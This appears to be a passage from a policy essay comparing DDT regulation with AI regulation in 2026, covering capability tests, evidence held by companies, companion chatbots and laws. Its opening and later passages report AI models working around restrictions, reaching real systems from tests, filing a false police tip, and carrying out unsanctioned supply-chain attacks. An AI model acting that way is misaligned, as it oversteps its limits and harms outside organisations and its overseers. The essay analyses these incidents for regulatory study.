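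Anthropic also searched 481 million records of its models' work and found four models that had reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. One attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded malicious software to a public site. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents are good evidence that the testing was careless and that the models can attack real systems, but poor evidence that they would knowingly attack anyone.

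*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), a second Anthropic report, describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. These actions are harder to attribute to mistaken instructions. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose staff marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

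Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin reports that in most of the cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how the models behave, and how well companies supervise their agents, than about new hacking skills. Anthropic has since built a tool that blocks an agent's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also reports that it checked recent tests run with its own isolation software and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems.

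### Do test results predict real harm?

The people who dispute the warnings doubt that a high test score leads to harm outside the test, though few of them deny the scores. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

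Their distinction helps explain the evidence on cyberattacks and biology. An agent that tries to break into a computer can tell within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can try again thousands of times. In the laboratory, feedback takes days, and a beginner may not know what went wrong. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, tests should predict real ability fairly well for hacking and poorly for laboratory work, which is roughly what researchers have found.

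To cause harm with a capable model, an attacker also needs a motive, a way to profit and a willingness to risk arrest, none of which depends on the model's ability. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. Those actors could still do much more harm, since the need for skilled labour is all that now prevents many attacks.

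Tests can also give false reassurance. They go out of date quickly, and a model that fails may succeed with more time or better instructions. AISI allowed for this when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the spending limit in the April tests. A failure therefore usually supports a narrower conclusion than a success, which proves that the model can do the task at least under the test's conditions.

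### Compared with what?

People also disagree about the baseline for measuring risk. Many developers and some of their critics hold that regulators should consider only marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The uplift trials followed this approach by giving the control group internet access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) went further by comparing a new model with one that was already available. It describes a trial of whether Beam, the new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 with a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial covered only one virus and was too small to give a statistically significant result.

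The result of a risk assessment can depend on whether the baseline is the internet or another AI model. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 20 percent over the previous one. A developer who compares each model only with the last will find a small added risk every time, but after ten models the chance will be about 6.2 times what it was at the start (1.2^10). American officials faced a similar problem with the separate uses of DDT.

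The argument for marginal risk is still sound for some decisions. If an equally capable model is free to download, keeping a new one off the market prevents little harm, so even a small drawback could outweigh the benefit. But a government deciding about the whole industry, or about how much to spend on defences, needs to know the total risk. A trial that compares using a model with using the internet alone comes closer to measuring that. The Beam trial could help to answer whether a company should release a particular model, but not whether such models are safe.

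Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. The comparison weakens the claim that Mythos was exceptional, but it doesn't show that either model was safe. It could equally mean that GPT-5.5 deserved more concern than it got.

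### Who gains from a warning?

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and started a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. Such a warning is also an advertisement to customers and investors that the product is extremely capable. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that models in AISI's tests found more when testers spent more money. If that continues, defenders will have to outspend attackers on AI, and some of that money will go to the companies that issued the warnings.

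A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. The British government did check, through AISI. Willison reads AISI's tests of Mythos Preview as supporting Anthropic's account, and AISI later supported OpenAI's rating of the Astra models. AISI does not sell models, but it depends on developers for access before release and, as an AI security institute, has some interest in the subject seeming important. Its detailed lists of caveats are a good sign, since an organisation that wanted only to alarm people would have had little reason to publish them.

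A company that tests its own model before release can also gain from finding no danger, because the model will then usually be easier to sell. Amazon, with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the study that confirmed an improvement only for radiological plans. Nemesys Insights also worked on the Beam trial. To their credit, Gupta and colleagues published their criteria and a partly unfavourable result. They also cite a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that none met a common reporting standard.

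The reports of unintended conduct are hard to explain as marketing, because few customers want an agent that attacks other companies or sends false tips to the police. These admissions are therefore more credible than claims about exceptional ability, though a company still decides how much outsiders see. OpenAI, for example, decided which week counted as the Hugging Face incident. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

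### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. AI models improve quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished the laboratory work for their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models used in the trial.

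The dilemma does not favour acting or waiting by itself, and cheap partial measures can soften it.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will be transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society feels the effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology does. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, set out the basis of this view and compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the new essay, Kapoor and colleagues criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

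They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they put less faith in keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want a broad set of defences and say resilience, which Aaron Wildavsky also favoured, is the most neglected. Resilience partly resolves the regulator's dilemma, because better security at hospitals and power companies is worth having whether or not the worst forecasts come true, and it works against human attackers too. Biology has fewer defences as cheap as a software update, so resilience alone is less convincing there.

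Their argument about slow institutions is reassuring only if attackers face the same delays as everyone else. A company may need months to approve a new system or install an update, but a criminal doesn't need anyone's approval. Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

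## How does the evidence about AI differ from the evidence about DDT?

Officials deciding what to do about DDT had dead birds, broken eggs and samples of contaminated soil as evidence. Most of the evidence about dangerous AI capabilities comes from tests of what models can do. The table lists seven differences, only some of which are reasons to act earlier.

| | DDT | AI | Consequence for a regulator |
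|---|---|---|---|
| What people have observed | Harm in the wild | Mostly ability in tests | Gather different evidence |
| What they are studying | One unchanging chemical | Models that developers replace within months | Gather evidence and decide faster |
| How harm comes about | Ordinary use | Misuse, or the model's own conduct | Act later with a general ban, earlier with safeguards |
| Who can collect the evidence | Anyone with eggs or soil | Mainly developers | Gather different evidence |
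| How to measure exposure | Parts per million | No agreed measure | Gather different evidence |
| How fast harm arrives | Over years | Possibly within hours | Act earlier if the harm could be very large |
| What remains afterwards | Residues | Copies of published models | Act earlier, before publication |

### From ability to harm

By 1958 Roy Barker could report that robins were dying under elms sprayed with DDT. When two AI models took over Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, no real company was harmed. A regulator who relies on that result has to assume that someone will want to use such a model for an attack, will get past the safeguards that the institute had switched off, and will find a target whose defenders fail to stop it.

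Each extra step lowers the chance that a given ability leads to harm. An attacker with an even chance at each of three steps would get through all of them one time in eight. But if twenty such attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 93 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people try, which a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) does not measure.

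The doubtful steps are a reason to wait, but most of the possible harm from AI is still ahead, so early action could prevent more of it than was possible with DDT. Americans had used most of the DDT they would ever use by the time Carson published. Better evidence about the doubtful steps would help more than another test of ability alone. Regulators could collect reports of real attacks, and testers could leave the safeguards on and have security staff defend the network.

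The evidence about AI differs greatly from the evidence about DDT, but the difference is one of degree. DDT's opponents also relied partly on tests. Ruckelshaus counted the mouse tumours against DDT even though nobody had found a person with cancer caused by it. And AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems.

### Ordinary use, misuse and the model's own conduct

DDT harmed birds even when farmers followed the label, because it spread beyond where they applied it. Most people who use a frontier model harm nobody, and the danger of cyberattacks comes from a small minority. A general ban would take the models away from everyone to stop that minority, so it needs stronger evidence than the DDT ban did. Measures aimed at the minority, such as safeguards and checks on who may use a model's hacking capabilities, burden other users less and make sense earlier.

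Harm from a model's own conduct is more like harm from DDT. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Someone who gave such a model a harmless task could cause damage without meaning to, as a farmer could by using DDT according to the label. Checking users' intentions would not prevent this. A regulator would need to know how often models do this in everyday work, and simulations give only suggestive evidence of that.

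### Seventeen months and eight months

EPA took 17 months to go from its notices on DDT in January 1971 to its order in June 1972. DDT was the same compound throughout, so eggshells from 1947 were still good evidence about the product on sale. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported the first AI model to take over its small test network. About eight months later, on 1 December, it reported that two models had taken over its hardest one. The real interval was probably shorter, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in September.

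One of these figures is the speed of a procedure and the other is the speed of a technology, so dividing one by the other means little. It is more useful to ask how far models would advance during a case as long as DDT's. The doubling times that AISI estimated, 8 months and later 4.7, refer to a "time horizon": the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the faster estimate covers the period since late 2024. Over m months, with a doubling time of T months, the length grows by a factor of

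2^(m/T)

The table applies both estimates to an imaginary case that opened in April 2026 and kept to DDT's timetable.

| Stage | Months after the notices | Date | Growth if T = 4.7 | Growth if T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 0 | April 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Final order | 17 | September 2027 | 12 times | 4 times |
| Order takes effect | 23.5 | End of March 2028 | 32 times | 8 times |

If the case began with evidence about models that could manage one-hour tasks, the order would apply to models that could manage tasks of four to twelve hours. This assumes that the trend continues, but AISI had measured the faster rate over little more than a year. The eight-month interval is even weaker evidence, since it depends on two networks with different designs, and a setup error gave the models a head start on the second network.

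Evidence from an older model can also overstate the danger, because the developer may fix a fault in the next version. The rapid replacement of models is therefore a reason to repeat short tests on each new one and to decide faster, but it does not by itself justify stricter limits.

### Who holds the evidence

Barker could study dead robins and Ratcliffe could study old eggs without help from a DDT manufacturer. The Department of Agriculture relied on manufacturers for safety data, but outsiders could compare its conclusions with what they found in fields and museums.

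Technology companies have much more control over the evidence about their products than DDT's makers had. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that these companies produce and hold the data that could justify regulating them. A company can withhold internal research, publish only favorable results, fund academics whose approach already suits it, and refuse data to everyone else without committing fraud. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

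A company can also influence a study in progress. Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics on a study of the 2020 American election. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the published results did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting air filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution.

Nearly all their examples come from social media. AI is easier to study in one respect, because anyone can question a chatbot, while outsiders cannot run Facebook's ranking system. AISI can even test models with their safeguards off, but only with the developers' permission, and tests do not show what millions of people are doing with the models. Anthropic could search 481 million records of its models' work for incidents because it owned the records. OpenAI wrote the definition of its "Critical" level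 for hacking and also judges whether its own models reach it. Before AISI's December test, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level for Astra.

When companies hold the data, a lack of bad news is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a warning has a 20 percent chance of being true, and a company's internal study would detect a real harm 80 percent of the time and never give a false alarm. If the company always publishes its results, silence lowers the probability of harm from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If it publishes only a quarter of its bad results, silence lowers the probability to about 17 percent, so a regulator who waits for the company to report learns very little.

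Bak-Coleman and colleagues nevertheless hold that policies threatening an industry's profits should follow clear evidence of harm. That standard worked tolerably well for DDT because outsiders could collect the evidence. When outsiders can't, companies benefit from not looking for harm. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children from its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Whoever is right, AI regulators need some evidence that has not been selected by developers.

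### Bogen's comparison with "forever chemicals"

Miranda Bogen argues in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that AI policy should learn from environmental health regulation. Her first example is PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. AI looks more like PFAS than like DDT in terms of who controls the data. If so, regulators may need longer than the ten years it took to get from warning to ban with DDT.

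Bogen mainly describes how regulators learned to deal with harm that builds up from small doses. By the early 1980s, American agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions. In 1983, a National Academy of Sciences report, the Red Book, divided the work into four stages: identifying the hazard, working out how harm changes with dose, estimating exposure, and combining the results into a description of the risk. The report also separated risk assessment, which means estimating a danger, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it.

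Bogen thinks people debating AI are confusing the two again. When a developer concludes that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much the developer's choice of test determined that conclusion. The DDT hearing supports her point. Sweeney's answer on cancer depended partly on how much unproven risk he would accept, but he presented it as a conclusion of law.

She does not expect better measurement to end such disputes. She cites Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, who defines risk as hazard plus outrage and warns that experts lose public trust when they consider only the hazard and ignore the outrage. Carson's complaint about consent was partly about this.

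Bogen admits that the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, and the physics of radiation, her other example, is stable. But new AI models keep appearing, and a minor change can alter how safe a model is. Restrictions on systems that produce text and images also affect free expression, unlike restrictions on industrial chemicals.

Her examples of PFAS and asbestos raise the same problem of selection bias as DDT, so they cannot show that slow harm from AI is likely. The comparison also fits deliberate attacks poorly, since PFAS cause harm without anyone misusing them. It is most useful for harms that might build up through ordinary use, such as when a hiring system keeps ranking some candidates too low.

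### Companion chatbots and the missing dose

Heavy use of companion chatbots may be the closest match to DDT, because any harm would come from ordinary use and build up slowly. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

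This is only a correlation. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The result is weaker evidence than Ratcliffe's first findings on eggshells, which at least showed a change that began when DDT came into use. Other surveys suggest the opposite. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large study of Japanese adults linked AI companions to greater well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

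With DDT, feeding experiments helped to settle whether the correlations were causal. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. This is a small effect, meaning that the average person in that group would be less lonely than roughly 54 percent of the one-day group. The two-week group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

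The trial is better evidence about cause than the Gallup survey, but it does not show that AI companions make people lonely. About 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. In the one-day group, 26 percent dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent in the two-week group. The true effect of years of use could still be larger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue similarly that a break of a few weeks from social media is unlikely to undo harm that took years to build up.

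It is also unclear what counts as a dose of chatbot use. With DDT, researchers could measure the concentration in an egg, in parts per million, and compare it with the thickness of the shell. Chatbot researchers have tried at least three measures of dose.

Minutes per day are the simplest measure of chatbot use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end, even allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, so growing loneliness may have led to longer conversations. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so a company's involvement does not always prevent unwelcome results from being published.

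In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but the amount of time they spent using it each day made no difference. The two trials are not directly comparable, because Fang's participants averaged about five minutes a day and Zhao's had to use ChatGPT for at least fifteen to qualify. But a regulator who wanted to limit exposure could not tell from them whether to measure it by minutes per day or by years of use.

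The third measure is how strongly the chatbot encourages a relationship with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the inner workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the longer of their two trials, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People who had a warmer version were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

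The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. If that pattern holds, toning down the warmest chatbots could make people more attached to them, whereas less DDE in an egg meant a thicker shell. People can also be exposed to more warmth without changing their habits. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior.

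Counting hours also wouldn't show what people use a chatbot for. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* warns against treating frequent use as dependence.

All this is a reason to start gathering different evidence soon, before setting limits on use. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who don't use AI are becoming rarer, which makes it harder to study what happens when someone starts. DDT researchers had the same problem, which Ratcliffe solved by using eggs from before the war. Researchers who want a similar baseline for chatbots will have to record it while there are still enough non-users.

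### Harm that may come all at once

The harm from DDT built up over many years of spraying, so officials who acted late could still prevent the harm that further spraying would have caused.

An AI model could complete a cyberattack before regulators had time to meet. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the model has taken over Zero Energy in that time. If a disastrous attack had a 1 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one during a 17-month case would be about 16 percent (1 − 0.99^17). There might be no smaller harm beforehand to serve as a warning.

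This is a strong reason to act earlier, but only where the damage could be very large and hard to repair. Nobody has yet seen an AI attack of that kind, and the 1 percent figure is invented. Smaller, sudden harms from AI are easier to learn from than DDT's harms were. Investigators described the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, while the thinning of eggshells went unnoticed for almost twenty years.

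### What nobody can take back

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then make any number of copies, and the developer can't recall them, just as a manufacturer can't recall DDT from soil.

DDT residues went on entering worms and birds after spraying stopped. An AI model's weights last even longer than those residues, since a copy does not break down. But the weights harm nobody until someone runs them, and they become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

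Publishing model weights also limits how long a regulator can safely wait. In 2025, according to AISI, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its internal evaluations, and later tests found smaller gaps. If a lag of 6 to 10 months applied to the abilities AISI reported in December 2026, a model with those abilities would become available for anyone to download sometime between June and October 2027. A case that opened in December 2026 and took 17 months would end in May 2028. These dates are only a rough guide, because AISI warns that past results do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

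This favours deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model before its weights are published, when a restriction can still prevent most of the harm. But withholding the weights makes independent research harder, because researchers can study a published model without asking its developer, much as biologists could study eggs. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, waiting is less risky than it was with DDT, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone in a day, provided nobody has stolen the weights.

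## Which regulatory tools from the DDT case could be used for AI?

Most of the regulatory tools from the DDT case now have some counterpart for AI, though several of these exist only in bills before Congress. A developer can switch off an AI model in a day, but no American federal law written for AI lets a regulator order the developer to do so. Officials had that kind of power over DDT but chose not to use it.

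### The law in December 2026

The AI laws already in force mostly regulate what developers disclose, not what they build or sell. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a developer tests for and reduces the worst risks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law have nearly identical disclosure rules. Illinois also requires outside audits.

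The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring risk assessments, security measures and incident reports from developers of the most capable models. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its separate duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It invites developers to show their models to the government before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The newest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, dates from 3 December (Targeted News Service).

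| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Risk assessments, security measures, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar disclosures, with some power to write further rules |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Enacted | Similar disclosures, plus outside audits |
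| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary government access before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Outside verification, no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release, outside verification |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability |

### Approval before sale

Federal registration did little to protect wildlife from DDT, because officials mainly checked whether a pesticide worked and nobody yet knew to look at eggshells. Approval before sale can catch only dangers that somebody already knows how to test for.

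Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government may be stricter in practice, since Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system in effect formalises the administration's current approach.

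Thirty days is long enough for hacking tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the AI Security Institute's hardest network in about 15 hours. It is too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked for eight weeks. The order doesn't cover biology anyway, so the government could pass a model without learning anything about its biological weapons risk.

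A check before release may also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test at OpenAI, so requiring a licence to sell the model would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally.

Any such check needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement of this kind would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Carson similarly complained that the Food and Drug Administration had too few inspectors to enforce its limits on pesticide residues. An understaffed licensing office must also either delay harmless models or approve models it has barely examined.

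### A fast interim stop

EPA could have suspended DDT but twice refused, largely because one more season of spraying did not look like an imminent hazard. The American government has already done something close to suspending two AI models. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

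The stop lasted 18 days, so it did far less harm than a permanent ban would have, and even a fairly small chance of serious danger could have justified it. Bullock leaves open whether the stop was wise, because people disagree about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. He objects to the method, because the government used export powers not designed for AI models, perhaps unlawfully, and gave Anthropic no due process. Without a known standard for a stop, a company can't tell what it has to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating its competitors the same way.

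Congress is considering clearer powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act.

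The SAFE AI Act would create emergency powers for models that pose what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If the final text uses that wording, it could repeat the weakness of the DDT law. The emergency powers would cover a model that was hacking into hospital systems, but not harm that builds up slowly, such as any harm from companion chatbots. A better test would also cover damage that is slow but hard to undo.

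No emergency order can recall a model whose weights the developer has already published.

### A slower full decision

An interim stop should lead to a proper decision, or officials may quietly drop it or leave it in place for years. The DDT hearing was slow, but it produced sworn testimony, cross-examination and written reasons that a court could review. The United States has nothing like it for AI. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, but were still asking for advice on the text when they published their outline in November.

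Holding a DDT-style hearing for each model would fail, because developers would replace the model before the hearing ended. A regulator could instead regulate an ability, for example by setting conditions for every model that can take over a hardened company network. Those conditions would still apply to later models with that ability. With DDT, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture spent almost three years on minor uses, one group at a time.

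American agencies usually make general decisions like this by writing rules. They publish a draft, invite comments and must consider them before issuing the final version. Bullock thinks the power to make rules was among the most valuable parts of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that later became the FRONTIER Act. California's law lacks this power, and as an example of the result he cites xAI, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

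*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the concern that companies might overwhelm a regulator with technical comments. It examines 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But comments are only one way to influence an agency, and the most important evidence may be in a company's own records, where no outside commenter can cite it.

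DDT stayed on sale while officials decided whether to ban it, so its makers gained from every delay. Under the MONITOR Act, a new AI model would have to wait for approval, which would give its developer a reason to hand over evidence quickly. But officials could then block a model simply by not answering, so a licensing law for AI would need a deadline. A similar problem arose with DDT in 1970, when a court had to rule that the Agriculture Secretary's silence on suspending it amounted to a refusal.

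### Outside scientific review

The scientific committee on DDT recommended faster action than EPA was willing to take. Montrose, the main manufacturer, had asked for the review but could not choose the reviewers.

Most American plans for AI audits lack this protection. In Illinois, the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, and he thinks that in the end only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring the most lenient ones. Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have also agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), but the agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

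The Great American AI Act would have required auditors to hold a revocable federal licence and follow conflict-of-interest rules. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators instead, while MONITOR and FRONTIER use independent verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. This is a good argument while the number stays small. But government testers need salaries competitive with those at AI companies, and a new administration can cut their budget.

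Massachusetts might be the first state to require independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed the requirement in July, but the House version of the bill omits it. The proposal will die on 5 January unless both chambers agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

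Even a good audit may have no effect if the developer can ignore it. Bullock notes that under the Great American AI Act, the regulator could have punished a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. EPA was also free to ignore its DDT committee's advice, but it had to make a public decision and defend it in court.

### A regulator separate from the promoter

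Moving pesticide licensing from the Department of Agriculture to EPA ended a conflict of interest. But EPA began its proceedings against DDT under a court order, so it is hard to say how much the move achieved by itself.

All three bills in Congress would give responsibility for AI to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. CAISI is already part of the department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate. Bullock favours making CAISI a separate regulatory agency, but he worries about Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Under the executive order, the NSA judges AI models' hacking ability. It has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may value the abilities it is supposed to treat as a danger.

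A separate agency can still depend on the industry for its experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, had thirteen writers and a small advisory group. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Moves like these show how small the pool of qualified people is, though they are not evidence of bias. A regulator could reduce the problem by making its staff wait before working for a company they have assessed, but this might make the jobs harder to fill.

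Companies also influence the law before any regulator exists. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

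### Lawsuits by citizens

The Environmental Defense Fund's federal suits over DDT were against the regulator, while the two main AI suits of November 2026 are against companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and warnings by the companies' own leaders. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

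The AI suits are harder for a judge to decide than the DDT case, in which the court relied on the Agriculture Secretary's own findings and left officials to weigh the science. No agency has made such findings in the AI suits, so the courts may have to judge the danger themselves. California has the easier task because it can point to an attack that investigators documented. The nonprofits are asking a court to prevent harm that has not yet occurred, and general warnings from executives are weaker evidence than a record of a break-in.

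Suing the federal government to make it act on AI would be difficult now. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and Congress has imposed no duty for AI like the one that let a court order cancellation notices for DDT. A new law could create such a duty and let citizens sue when officials fail to act. But companies could use the same right to demand quick approvals, and judges might end up managing a technical agency, as Judge Robb complained in the DDT case.

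Lawsuits can bring company records into the open, but they can also discourage companies from keeping them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a possible fault in an email, an opponent may later use it in court. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to document risks and let courts compare a company's records with its competitors'.

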